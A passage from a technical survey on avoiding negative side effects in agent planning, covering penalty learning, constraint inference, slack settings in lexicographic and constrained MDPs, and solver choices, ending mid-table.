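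The feedback formats include most of those above. Some add a severity label, so the agent does not confuse mild harm with severe harm. In a ranking query, a person picks the safer of two actions. If both are safe, the person picks at random, and the agent still records the other action as harmful. Gaze data require no explicit answer, because the agent compares the person's gaze with the outcomes of its actions.

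Tests in four simulated domains confirmed that corrections work with little feedback and that other formats work better when combined with them. The best order varied by domain. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot pushed a box through hazard zones, but after corrections when a robot moved among vases. The best order is hard to predict, which is a reason to let the agent choose. Overall, the adaptive method matched or beat the alternatives in reducing side effects.

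Anand and Saisubramanian's figures don't fully support their claim that the method achieved this without substantially affecting the task. In the vase domain, the average task cost rose from 36 for an agent that ignored side effects to 63. In outdoor navigation it rose from 36.1 to 49.2. Both domains had unavoidable side effects, and the agent used an equally weighted sum, so nothing limited the task loss. A designer could limit it by using the same queries with a slack. The answers in these tests came from a simulation that assumed accurate and immediate feedback, and Anand and Saisubramanian leave user studies to future work.

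### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also show which states people avoid even though passing through them would have been worthwhile. Constraint inference looks for these states. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, apply it to groups of people who want different things but follow the same prohibitions, such as drivers who prefer different roads but all keep to the speed limit.

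They assume that people choose trajectories at random but favour those with higher reward. For a person with preference weights $w$, let $G_w(\zeta)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\zeta$, and let $C$ be the set of forbidden states. A trajectory that avoids $C$ has probability

$$\Pr(\zeta \mid C, w) = \frac{e^{G_w(\zeta)}}{Z(C,w)}, \qquad Z(C,w)=\sum_{\zeta' \text{ avoids } C} e^{G_w(\zeta')} ,$$

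and every other trajectory has probability zero. The algorithm alternates between two tasks. It estimates which type of person produced each demonstration, and then updates each type's preferences and the shared constraints. To find constraints, it considers the states that no demonstrator visited and forbids whichever one makes the demonstrations most probable. It repeats this until the improvement falls below a threshold.

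Suppose two paths have equal reward and all ten demonstrators take the left one. The probability of this is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, if both paths are open, and 1 if the right path is forbidden. This is good evidence for a constraint, but the demonstrators may instead have shared a habit or a preference that the model leaves out. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because, for given preferences, forbidding a state that nobody visited removes terms from $Z$ and can never make the demonstrations less probable. Only the threshold prevents the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited state.

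A test by Shah and colleagues shows this problem. On a 6-by-6 grid, one simulated expert preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten unlabelled trajectories from each expert, the algorithm correctly identified the water tiles as forbidden. It also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither expert happened to visit.

An inferred constraint also doesn't measure how severe a side effect is. People who carry boxes around a rug take the same path whether they regard dirt on it as a disaster or a minor nuisance. Inferred constraints are more useful as questions for the user. The robot can provisionally treat each one as locked, as Zhang and colleagues do with unknown features, and ask whether violating it is forbidden, undesirable or harmless.

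## Setting how much task performance may be given up

An agent that has learned a penalty still needs a slack $\delta$ before it can plan. In the four-route example, A takes 10 steps with a penalty of 10, B takes 12 with a penalty of 5, C takes 14 with a penalty of 4, and D takes 16 with none. With a slack of 1, a deterministic robot stays on A, and one that can randomise takes B on half of its runs, which lowers the average penalty only to 7.5.

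More slack allows routes with lower side-effect penalties, but too much can let the agent abandon its task. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Saisubramanian and colleagues used for box-pushing, a robot that never delivers the box has a total cost of $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, compared with about 8.0 for route A. A slack of 12 therefore permits the robot to stand still for ever. This does no harm while D is available, because D has no penalty either and the robot breaks the tie by choosing the lower task cost. But if every route crosses the rug, only standing still avoids the penalty, so the robot never delivers the box. A designer who discounts costs should keep the slack too small to permit standing still for ever, or add a separate requirement that the robot complete the task.

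### Computing the smallest slack that avoids the damage

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid the side effect altogether. Its inputs are the task model, the environment $E$ and the function $N$, which gives the probability that an action causes the effect. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set $\delta = \infty$.
2. Solve the task model and record the optimal task value from the start state.
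3. Disable every action with $N((s,a),E) > 0$ by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
4. Check whether the agent can still complete the task. If it can't, return $\delta = \infty$.
5. Otherwise, solve the reduced model and record its optimal task value from the same start state.
6. Set $\delta$ to the absolute difference between the two values and return it.

In terms of costs, if $\hat{C}_0$ is the lowest task cost in the reduced model, the result is

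$$\delta = \hat{C}_0 - C_0^{*} .$$

In the full model, the best of the four routes takes 10 steps. Disabling the pushes over the rug removes A, B and C, and the remaining route takes 16 steps, so the slack is 6. With a discount factor of 0.95, the slack is about $11.2 - 8.0 = 3.2$, so the planner that uses it must discount costs in the same way.

The proof must show that a slack of $\delta$ is enough to avoid the side effect and that no smaller slack is. A clean policy, meaning one that never causes the side effect, takes no disabled action in any state it can reach. The reduced model therefore includes every clean policy, and each costs at least $\hat{C}_0$, so each loses at least $\delta$ on the task. The best policy in the reduced model is clean and loses exactly $\delta$. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue by contradiction but rely on the same two facts.

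The result holds for the start state used in the calculation. If half of all jobs start in a corner from which the shortest route avoids the rug, those jobs need no slack, and the average over all jobs is 3. The result also concerns the loss on the whole task, so a planner that divides the slack among individual states may need a larger total to find route D.

### What the algorithm takes for granted

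The algorithm assumes that the agent knows which actions cause the side effect. An agent that has learned this from feedback can miss harmful actions or mark harmless ones as damaging. If the robot has received only lenient approval and nobody objected to the mild damage on route C, the reduced model keeps C, the algorithm returns 4, and the robot dirties the rug while predicting a penalty of zero. If a demonstration instead led the robot to mark a harmless push on D as damaging, the reduced model has no route left and the algorithm returns infinity. A regression model may also predict a small penalty for a harmless action, so the implementer has to choose a cut-off below which an action counts as clean.

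Rare effects cause a similar problem, because step 3 disables an action however unlikely the damage is. Given a 12-step route with a 0.1 per cent chance of damage and a 16-step route with none, the algorithm returns a slack of 4 even if the damage is mild. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this case by considering only effects that are certain to occur.

The proof also requires exact solutions. Suppose an approximate planner misses A and reports B, with 12 steps, as the optimum. The algorithm then returns a slack of 4 steps, which still permits D as long as the robot measures its loss from 12 steps. If a better planner later finds A, the limit falls to 14 steps and excludes D. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that solving the models approximately may not yield the minimum slack. Their planner still reduces side effects as far as the given slack permits.

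### When the answer is infinite

If rug covers the whole floor, step 3 disables every push and the robot can't move the box at all. The algorithm then leaves the slack at its initial value of infinity, because no delay, however long, would let the robot finish without damage. An infinite slack shows the designer that the side effect is unavoidable, but it isn't a usable setting. The user then has to specify the slack, as they also do when the algorithm returns a finite value they find too large.

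A finite slack still exists for the more modest aim of reaching the lowest penalty of any policy that completes the task. The designer can find it by minimising the penalty first, then the task cost among the policies that attain that minimum. Without route D, the lowest penalty is 4 and the robot needs 14 steps to complete the task at that penalty, so the slack is 4.

For unavoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack to 15 per cent of the expected task cost, because the algorithm had typically returned slacks within 15 per cent of that cost when side effects were avoidable. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* makes the weaker claim that this held for most problem instances.

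That figure comes from a handful of small grids and isn't a general rule. In the four-route example, an allowance of 15 per cent on 10 steps is 1.5 steps, which is too small for a deterministic robot to leave route A. If the same rug lay on a journey 90 steps longer, the allowance would be 15 steps, although the detour would still take only 6. A percentage therefore tends to be too small for short jobs and too large for long ones.

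Saisubramanian and colleagues needed more slack in another experiment, in which a person could lower speed limits or fill potholes. The slack allowed for the car's resulting slower journeys. They varied it from 0 to 25 per cent of the optimal task value, and the car avoided all side effects at 25 per cent. At 15 per cent, the penalty fell considerably if the person would also tolerate some of the original damage.

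### How much the computed slack matters

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the slack computed by the algorithm by giving agents 40 to 100 per cent of it, on problems where side effects were avoidable. The agents had learned their penalties from 7,000 queries or 100 episodes of exploration. As the slack increased, the penalty tended to fall and the task cost changed very little. The researchers concluded that the computed slacks were reasonable.

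The effect on the task is small partly because of the test problems. If the full slack is at most 15 per cent of the task cost, moving from 40 to 100 per cent of it can add at most 9 per cent to that cost. In the four-route example, the full slack is 60 per cent of the task cost, so the same change would add much more. An agent can't use extra slack to avoid damage that it hasn't learned to recognise, and *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reports that extra slack made no difference with some forms of feedback.

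The sweep also gives no reason to expect the penalty to decline smoothly in every environment. With a slack of 2.4 steps, 40 per cent of the full 6, a deterministic robot takes B and has a penalty of 5. With 5.9 steps it takes C and has a penalty of 4. It needs all 6 steps to take D, which has no penalty. A designer who rounds the slack down slightly therefore loses most of the benefit. A robot that can randomise avoids this problem because, with a slack of 5.9, it can take D on nearly every run and average a penalty of only 0.125.

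### Paying too much for the last unit of damage

The main flaw of the slack formulation is that the agent will use all of its slack for even a trivial reduction in damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which an agent can avoid side effects completely with a slack of 50 per cent of its optimal task value, but would have an expected penalty of 3 with a slack of 25 per cent. Giving up the additional 25 per cent of task value therefore reduces the expected penalty by only three units, which they say may be undesirable in many problems.

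The algorithm makes this worse because it targets a penalty of exactly zero. Suppose the box brushes the fringe of the rug on route D, which adds a penalty of 0.1, and the only route with no penalty takes 30 steps. The algorithm then returns 20 instead of 6. The additional 14 steps reduce the penalty by only 0.1, out of the original 10.

A designer can avoid this by plotting side effects against task loss and stopping where another unit of task loss reduces side effects too little. The table shows how much each change of route reduces side effects in the original example.

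| Change of route | Extra steps | Penalty avoided | Penalty avoided per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C to D | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B to D | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

An owner who wants each extra step to avoid at least two units of penalty should stop at B, with a slack of 2. If one unit per step is enough, the owner should go on to D, with a slack of 6. In this second case, a designer who checks the routes in order of length would stop too early, because going from B to C avoids only 0.5 units per step. C isn't a corner of the curve, so the designer should compare B directly with D, which avoids 1.25 units per extra step.

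The designer can find the corners of this curve without knowing the routes in advance. One end is the best policy for the task alone, and the other is the fastest policy among those with the lowest penalty. In the example, these are A and D, which differ by 6 steps and 10 units of penalty. A weighted sum with $w = 6/10$ gives both a total of 16. Solving the MDP with that weight produces B, with a total of 15, so B is a corner between them. The designer then repeats the procedure for A and B with $w = 0.4$, and for B and D with $w = 0.8$. Neither weight produces a policy with a lower total, so the curve is complete after five solutions.

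A minimum rate of return is also an exchange rate. Requiring at least $r$ units of penalty avoided per step leads to the same choice as a weighted sum with $w = 1/r$, apart from ties. The slack still has a use as a cap, and the designer can combine the two:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C_1^{\pi} + r\, C_0^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_0^{\pi} \le C_0^{*} + \delta .$$

With $r = 0$, this is the original slack formulation. With $r = 1$ and a slack of 4, the totals for A, B and C are 20, 17 and 18, so a deterministic robot takes B and leaves two steps of slack unused. A positive $r$ prevents waste, but it makes the choice depend again on the scale of the penalty, as in a weighted sum.

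An owner who can't name a rate may still know how much damage is acceptable. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the agent a slack and the user a separate tolerance threshold for the penalty. The user rearranges the surroundings only if the agent's penalty exceeds the threshold. The threshold can also limit how much slack the agent uses. With a slack of 6 and a tolerance of 5 units, the robot can stop at B because B already meets the tolerance.

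The waste also occurs when the task doesn't come first. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ranks obeying norms above its reward. Because this strict ordering can be too rigid, the paper proposes a tolerance margin, which an expert has to set. In its example, action $a$ has an expected violation of 0 and a reward of 10, $c$ has 0.2 and 15, and $b$ has 1 and 20. The strict ordering selects $a$, and a margin of 0.5 would allow $c$. With a margin above 1, the agent would take $b$ for its higher reward, but moving from $c$ to $b$ gains only 6.25 units of reward per unit of added violation, compared with 25 for moving from $a$ to $c$.

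### Asking the people affected

No algorithm can determine how long a person is willing to wait for a result with fewer side effects. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes a 2021 study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein of users' attitudes to side effects. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of them to take two surveys, one about a robot vacuum cleaner and one about a self-driving car, and obtained 183 valid responses for each.

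The surveys described a robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and a car that drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, or braked harshly at stop signs. The surveys covered whether respondents would tolerate such effects, trust the system, help reduce the effects, and accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route.

Tolerance for side effects varied among participants and depended on severity. Participants would generally tolerate mild to moderate effects but wanted the system to reduce them as far as possible. According to Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 76.66 per cent were willing to tolerate the household robot's side effect. Participants were also generally willing to accept a longer route or a similar loss of performance. They responded more positively for the car, and Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also take detours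 to avoid bumpy roads.

These answers support using a soft constraint, since most participants accepted some damage and some delay. They don't determine the slack, because a person who would accept a longer route might accept one extra minute or ten. The answers also concern imagined situations, and someone who lives with a slow robot may become less patient. Nearly a quarter of participants didn't say they would tolerate the wet wall, so a single factory setting would suit some owners badly.

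Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also found that 74.45 per cent of participants were willing to rearrange the surroundings for the household robot and 92.5 per cent supported such changes for the car. These changes reduce the need for slack. For example, if the owner moves the rug off the shortest route, the robot needs none.

Later work has focused more on other parts of the problem. Anand and Saisubramanian use adaptive queries to learn which actions are harmful, and the planner by Rustagi and colleagues can infer from expert behaviour which order of objectives applies where, but neither method measures how much delay a user would accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing the user solutions for a range of slacks instead of a single value, because choosing the right slack otherwise requires a deep understanding of the trade-offs.

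The corners of the trade-off curve suggest good questions to ask the owner. In the four-route example, the designer can ask whether the owner would accept two more steps to halve the dirt, and then whether they would accept another four to remove the rest. An owner who accepts only the first trade should get a slack of 2, and one who accepts both should get 6. An owner might also reject B but accept D, because a half-dirty rug needs cleaning just as much as a dirty one. In that case the problem is the penalty, which counts halving the dirt as an improvement even though the owner doesn't value it.

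The questions should use units that people recognise. If a step takes three seconds and the robot makes 20 runs a day, choosing D over A adds 18 seconds to each run, or six minutes a day. The owner may find one of these figures easier to judge than the other.

Some people will find it easier to state a deadline than a permitted delay. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses fixed thresholds like this, and improving an objective beyond its threshold brings no benefit. In the example, a threshold of 16 steps has the same effect as a slack of 6, until someone moves the furniture and the shortest route takes 18 steps. The slack then allows 24 steps, but no route can meet the threshold, so the robot takes the fastest one regardless of the rug. A deadline is therefore suitable when a delivery must arrive by a certain time. If the layout of the household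 changes and the owner only minds unnecessary delay, a slack is the better choice.

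## Computing a policy when the model is known

Given a penalty, a slack and the transition probabilities, a planner can compute a policy with either of two families of algorithms. Lexicographic value iteration gives every state a small share of the slack and removes the actions that exceed it. Constrained optimisation applies the whole slack to the expected cost of a run. It finds the best policy, but that policy may have to choose actions at random and may suit only the starting state it was computed for.

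### Lexicographic value iteration

Value iteration is a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs. It starts with a guess at the cost from each state onwards and repeatedly improves it:

$$V_0(s) \leftarrow \min_{a} Q_0(s,a), \qquad Q_0(s,a) = c_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_0(s') .$$

Once the values converge, $V_0(s)$ is the lowest expected task cost from state $s$, and $Q_0(s,a)$ is the expected task cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Wray and colleagues extended the algorithm to ranked objectives in 2015, and the extension can be applied to a task and a side-effect penalty.

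1. Run value iteration on the task cost.
2. In each state, keep only the actions within a local slack $\eta$ of the best one:
$$A_1(s) = \{\, a : Q_0(s,a) - V_0(s) \le \eta \,\}.$$
3. Run value iteration on the penalty, using only the actions in $A_1(s)$.
4. In each state, choose the remaining action with the lowest expected penalty.

If there is a third objective, the planner filters the remaining actions again, this time by their loss on the penalty.

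The designer states a slack $\delta$ for the whole run, so the planner has to convert it into a local slack. Wray and colleagues use

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta .$$

To see why this is safe, suppose the robot takes a kept action at the first step and acts optimally from then on. It loses at most $\eta$. If it takes kept actions at the first two steps, it loses at most $\eta + \gamma\eta$, because discounting shrinks the second loss. If it takes kept actions for ever, the losses form a geometric series:

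$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} = \delta .$$

The total loss therefore can't exceed the slack. The argument works from any state, so the limit still holds if someone moves the robot.

Value iteration also converges when the task comes first in every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The planner can stop once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ between sweeps, since every value is then within $\varepsilon$ of its limit. If different groups of states rank the objectives differently, the proof needs the further assumption that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. Wray and colleagues show that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium between the groups, meaning no group can do better by changing only its own actions.

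They timed the algorithm on street maps of ten American cities and compared it with a weighted sum. The table gives the times in seconds for five of the cities.

| City | States | Weighted sum | Lexicographic, ordinary processor | Lexicographic, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
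| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

Across the ten cities, ranking the objectives took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as combining them in a weighted sum, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the sum. The number of states was a poor predictor of running time. San Francisco took 17 times as long as Los Angeles on a CPU, although its model was slightly smaller. The GPU helped most on the slow maps because it can update many states at once.

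### Why the local slack is too cautious

The geometric series assumes that the robot loses the full local slack at every step forever. On a real detour, the robot usually makes one suboptimal choice at a junction and then follows the chosen route as quickly as it can.

The four routes across and around the rug show how much this matters. Suppose the robot's first step commits it to a route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest slack that permits the clean route D is 3.17, and the local slack is then only $0.05 \times 3.17 = 0.16$. The last column of the table gives the total slack a designer would have to state for the algorithm to keep each route.

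| Route | Discounted length | Loss compared with A | Total slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.03 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9.19 | 1.17 | 23.4 |
| C | 10.25 | 2.22 | 44.4 |
| D | 11.20 | 3.17 | 63.4 |

With a slack of 3.17, only A remains, so the robot crosses the rug just as it would with no slack. The figures in the last column are also useless as limits, because a slack of about 12 already lets the robot stand still forever.

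Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee and say that a designer can relax it in practice. But a larger local slack can leave the robot standing still for ever. If the robot can wait, waiting one step loses about 0.60 at the start and 0.95 just before the goal. A local slack of 1.17, which is just enough to keep B, therefore permits waiting in every state along the way. Standing still for ever has no penalty and B has a penalty of 5, so the robot never sets off. With a local slack of 3.17, D and standing still both have a penalty of zero, so the planner needs another round of value iteration on the task cost to choose between them.

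Discounting also affects which delays the algorithm allows. With steps of equal cost, waiting once when the goal is $n$ steps away loses $\gamma^n$. At a discount factor of 0.95, this loss falls below 0.16 only when the goal is at least 36 steps away, so the algorithm allows a pause early in a long journey but forbids the same pause near the end. Without discounting, the formula gives a local slack of zero, so the algorithm only breaks exact ties.

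*Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) showed that policies computed with local slacks can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. In the route example, raising A's penalty from 10 to 10 million doesn't change the algorithm's choice, because the algorithm discards the other routes before it evaluates the penalty. The best policy within the same total slack takes D and does no damage.

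### One constraint for the whole run

Pineda and colleagues proposed solving the problem as a series of CMDPs instead. The planner first minimises the task cost alone and records the optimum $C_0^{*}$. It then minimises the penalty subject to a task cost of at most $C_0^{*}+\delta$. With more objectives, each solution sets the limit for the next problem in the same way. The slack $\delta$ applies to the whole task rather than to each state, so the robot can use all of it at one junction.

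Each problem in the series is a linear program. Like the program of Zhang and colleagues for locked features, it uses the expected counts $x(s,a)$ of each action in each state, known as occupation measures. For a robot that starts in $s_0$ and stops at a goal, with no discounting, the second problem is

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_1(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T(s',a',s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_0,\\ 0 & \text{for every other non-goal state,}\end{cases}$$

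$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_0(s,a) \le C_0^{*} + \delta .$$

The sums run over non-goal states. The equations make the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, except for the start, which it leaves one more time because it begins there. Together they also ensure that the robot enters a goal exactly once, which Miura and colleagues write as an additional equation. The final inequality is the task constraint. For a discounted problem, the designer multiplies the second sum in the equations by $\gamma$, replaces the right-hand side with the probability of starting in $s$, and writes one equation for every state.

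The planner reads the policy off the solution by dividing the expected count of each action by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')} .$$

If the total is zero, the robot never reaches that state under the plan, and the formula leaves its action there open.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why a robot can't do better by remembering what it did earlier in the run. For any policy, the formula above produces a memoryless one with the same expected counts from the same start. Expected costs depend only on these counts, so the two policies have the same task cost and penalty. The memoryless policy may need to randomise even if the original did not.

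In the route example, the program reduces to choosing the probabilities $x_A, x_B, x_C, x_D$ of the four routes. Without discounting, a slack of 3 gives

$$\min \; 10x_A + 5x_B + 4x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 10x_A + 12x_B + 14x_C + 16x_D \le 13,$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution takes B on three runs in four and D on the fourth, which averages 13 steps and a penalty of 3.75. With a slack of 6, the program chooses D every time.

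Most solvers also report a shadow price for the task constraint, which is the rate at which the lowest penalty falls as the slack grows. Here it is 1.25 units of penalty per step, the rate of exchange between B and D. A designer can compare this with the rate the owner considers worthwhile, without computing the rest of the trade-off curve.

The designer can break ties in favour of the task by adding the task cost as a third objective, with no slack on the penalty. The limit on the penalty should still include a small numerical tolerance, because rounding errors could otherwise leave the last program without a solution.

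### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an example from Miura and colleagues, two paths lead from the start to the goal. The upper path has a task cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, while the lower one has a task cost of 1 and a secondary cost of 0. With a slack of 0.3, the only permitted deterministic policy takes the upper path, and its secondary cost is 1. A robot that takes the lower path with probability 0.3 has an average task cost of 0.3 and an average secondary cost of 0.7. Lexicographic value iteration can't find this policy because it selects only one action per state.

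A weighted sum doesn't reliably recover it either, even with the right weight. The mixture is optimal only at a weight of 1, where the two paths tie, as B and D do in the route example. An ordinary MDP solver may then return the lower path, with a task loss of 1 instead of the permitted 0.3. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point for Lagrange multipliers in general, which are the weights that fold constraints into the objective. The optimal policy is among those that minimise the sum at the optimal multipliers, but many other policies may minimise it too, and some of them violate the constraints.

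The policy usually randomises very little. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and with a single task constraint, such a solution randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Simplex solvers return a corner solution. Some interior-point solvers do so only if the user requests it, and otherwise their policies may randomise in many states for no benefit.

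Even a single random choice in a policy can be undesirable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as concerns. Stored pseudorandom numbers make a run reproducible, but they won't give an owner a satisfying explanation of why the robot crossed the rug today and went around it yesterday.

Ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder. The linear program can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless one exists for a large class of difficult problems. Pineda and colleagues showed this for relaxed lexicographic orderings, using a result that Eugene Feinberg proved for CMDPs in 2000.

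The proof for CMDPs uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Turn each of the $N$ points into a state and each link into an action, and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves the starting point $s_0$. A deterministic policy that returns to $s_0$ every $m$ steps has a total reward of

$$1 + \gamma^{m} + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{m}} .$$

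If two constraints require the total to be at least and at most $1/(1-\gamma^{N})$, a deterministic policy can meet both only by returning to $s_0$ after exactly $N$ steps. It can't visit any other point twice before returning, because it would then be stuck in a loop that never reaches $s_0$. The policy therefore traces a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast way to tell whether such a policy exists would also solve the original puzzle quickly.

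This is a worst-case result. With four routes, a planner can quickly check every deterministic policy. The difficulty arises in large models where many separate choices use up the same slack, and the planner has to find the best combination that fits within it.

### Dependence on the starting point

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best policy under a constraint depends on where runs begin. An agent in the left state can stay or move right, and an agent in the right state can only stay. There is a main reward and a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns 0 of both, staying on the right earns 1 of both, and moving right earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

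Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. The constraint is

$$\beta(p-1) + (1-\beta) \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta} .$$

The main reward is higher when the agent moves, so the best $p$ is the lowest one allowed. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If three quarters of runs start there, it stays with probability 2/3. If half or fewer start there, it always moves, because the runs that start on the right earn enough of the constrained reward to make up for those that start on the left.

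A slack can behave in the same way. Suppose half of the robot's jobs start in the kitchen and half in the hall, and each room has a clean detour that takes six extra steps. The detour avoids 10 units of penalty on a kitchen job and 5 on a hall job. If the slack allows an average loss of three steps per job, the best policy always takes the detour in the kitchen and never in the hall. Kitchen jobs then lose six steps and hall jobs lose none, so an owner can't rely on the slack to keep the average loss from each room to three steps.

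To prevent this, the designer can solve a separate program for each starting room, so that the robot takes each detour on half of the runs from the corresponding room. This is fairer to people waiting for kitchen jobs, but it avoids an average of 3.75 units of damage per run instead of 5. If the routes from both rooms share a corridor, the two policies may require different actions there, so the robot has to remember where it started.

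The planner also has to compute a new policy if someone moves the robot to a place that the plan never visits. It should deduct the slack that the robot has already used. Otherwise, a robot with a slack of 2 could take a two-step detour, replan with a fresh slack of 2 and take another, losing four steps in total. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that strict orderings avoid the need for both randomisation and separate starting points when all objectives are discounted, but strict orderings allow no slack.

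### Searching only the states that matter

The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, including states that no reasonable policy would reach, so it becomes impractical for large models. Miura and colleagues therefore developed a heuristic search that builds the model outwards from the start state and generates states only when a promising policy could reach them.

The method uses I-dual, an existing search algorithm for constrained problems. I-dual works on a partial model and treats the states at the model's edge as temporary goals, each with an estimate of every cost still to come. It solves the linear program on the partial model with these estimates included, then expands the edge states that the solution reaches. It repeats this until the solution no longer reaches the edge. If the estimates never exceed the true costs, the final policy is optimal for the whole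 model.

Better estimates reduce the number of states to generate. The first problem in the series has no constraint, so a standard search algorithm such as LAO* can solve it. Miura and colleagues modified that search to update lower bounds for all the costs at once, and I-dual then uses these bounds in the constrained problems. The modification requires non-negative costs. Because LAO* stops at a small tolerance, the planner may leave an equally small part of the slack unused. In the experiments, however, the policies had the same values as those from the full linear program.

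The tests covered three domains, with objectives listed here in order of priority. In RaceTrack, a car minimises its time to the finish, then changes in velocity, then entries into unsafe places. In SearchRescue, a vehicle minimises rescue time, then fuel use. In the third domain, a hybrid car plans its route and decides when to run its engine, minimising travel time, then energy use, then switching the engine on and off. The table gives planning times in seconds, with a slack of 1 on every objective except the lowest-ranked.

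| Problem | States in the full model | Full linear program | I-dual alone | I-dual with bounds from LAO* | States generated with these bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, "blank" | 74,636 | 812.6 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 3,429 |
| RaceTrack, "sym" | 61,862 | 142.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 | 3,803 |
| RaceTrack, "track1" | 14,270 | 84.7 | 187.0 | 81.1 | 7,818 |
| Hybrid car, Amherst–Northampton | 34,777 | 195.4 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 2,605 |
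| Hybrid car, Northampton–Holyoke | 34,945 | 83.5 | 49.0 | 41.4 | 2,241 |

The search is fastest where most of the model is irrelevant. On "track1" it had to generate more than half of the states, and solving a new linear program every round cancelled most of the benefit. I-dual alone was slower than the full program on two of the tracks. On "sym" with slacks of 0.1, it took 378.7 seconds, compared with 57.9 for the full program, because its estimates gave the search too little guidance.

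The SearchRescue models on 5-by-5 grids had tens of millions of states. With limits of one hour of processor time and 2 gigabytes of memory, the full linear program solved none of the random instances. The search methods solved 17 to 28 of the 30 instances in each setting and typically generated only a few thousand states.

Miura and colleagues also compared the quality of the policies from their method and from lexicographic value iteration. In SearchRescue, the costs under local slacks jumped as the slack increased, while the randomised policies allowed finer trade-offs between time and fuel. On the "blank" track, lexicographic value iteration did not give up any time for the other objectives, but its results on those objectives were not much worse. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, although those from local slacks fluctuated more. In practice, the difference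 was therefore much smaller than in Pineda and colleagues' worst case.

These comparisons don't test the cautious formula, however, because the problems had no discounting and the formula would have given a local slack of zero. Miura and colleagues instead plotted the local slack for each action on the same scale as the total slack for a whole run. When the two values are equal, the local slack permits a larger total loss, which favors lexicographic value iteration.

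### Why a slack always leaves a permitted policy

Miura and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is certain to reach the goal if at least one policy is certain to reach it and every policy that might not reach it has an infinite expected task cost. The proof follows the series of constrained problems. The first is an ordinary problem, which by an established theorem has an optimal policy that is certain to reach the goal. This policy has the lowest task cost, so it meets the next problem's limit of $C_0^{*}+\delta$ for any slack $\delta$ of zero or more. The next problem therefore has at least one permitted policy. Its optimal solution meets every limit in the problem after it, and so on down the ranking. Since each solution keeps the expected task cost finite, the robot is certain to reach the goal.

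The slack formulation sets every limit relative to a solution that the planner has already found, so at least one policy satisfies it. A fixed budget can be impossible to meet because it is set without such a solution.

The second condition fails if waiting has zero cost. For example, if the task cost counts only the energy used for driving, a parked robot has a finite task cost and causes no side effects, so the planner may prefer parking to any delivery. The condition also fails with discounting, which makes the cost of never finishing finite. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee should use undiscounted costs and assign a positive cost to every time step before the goal.

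### Choosing a solver

For a model with up to tens of thousands of states, the full linear program is the natural choice. It uses the slack exactly, requires only a standard solver and gives the shadow price of further delay. The main reasons to use another method are that the model is too large, that the owner objects to randomisation, or that the robot can't observe its state.

| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
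|---|---|---|
| Moderate number of states and a known start | Full linear program | The policy may randomise, and new starting points need new solutions |
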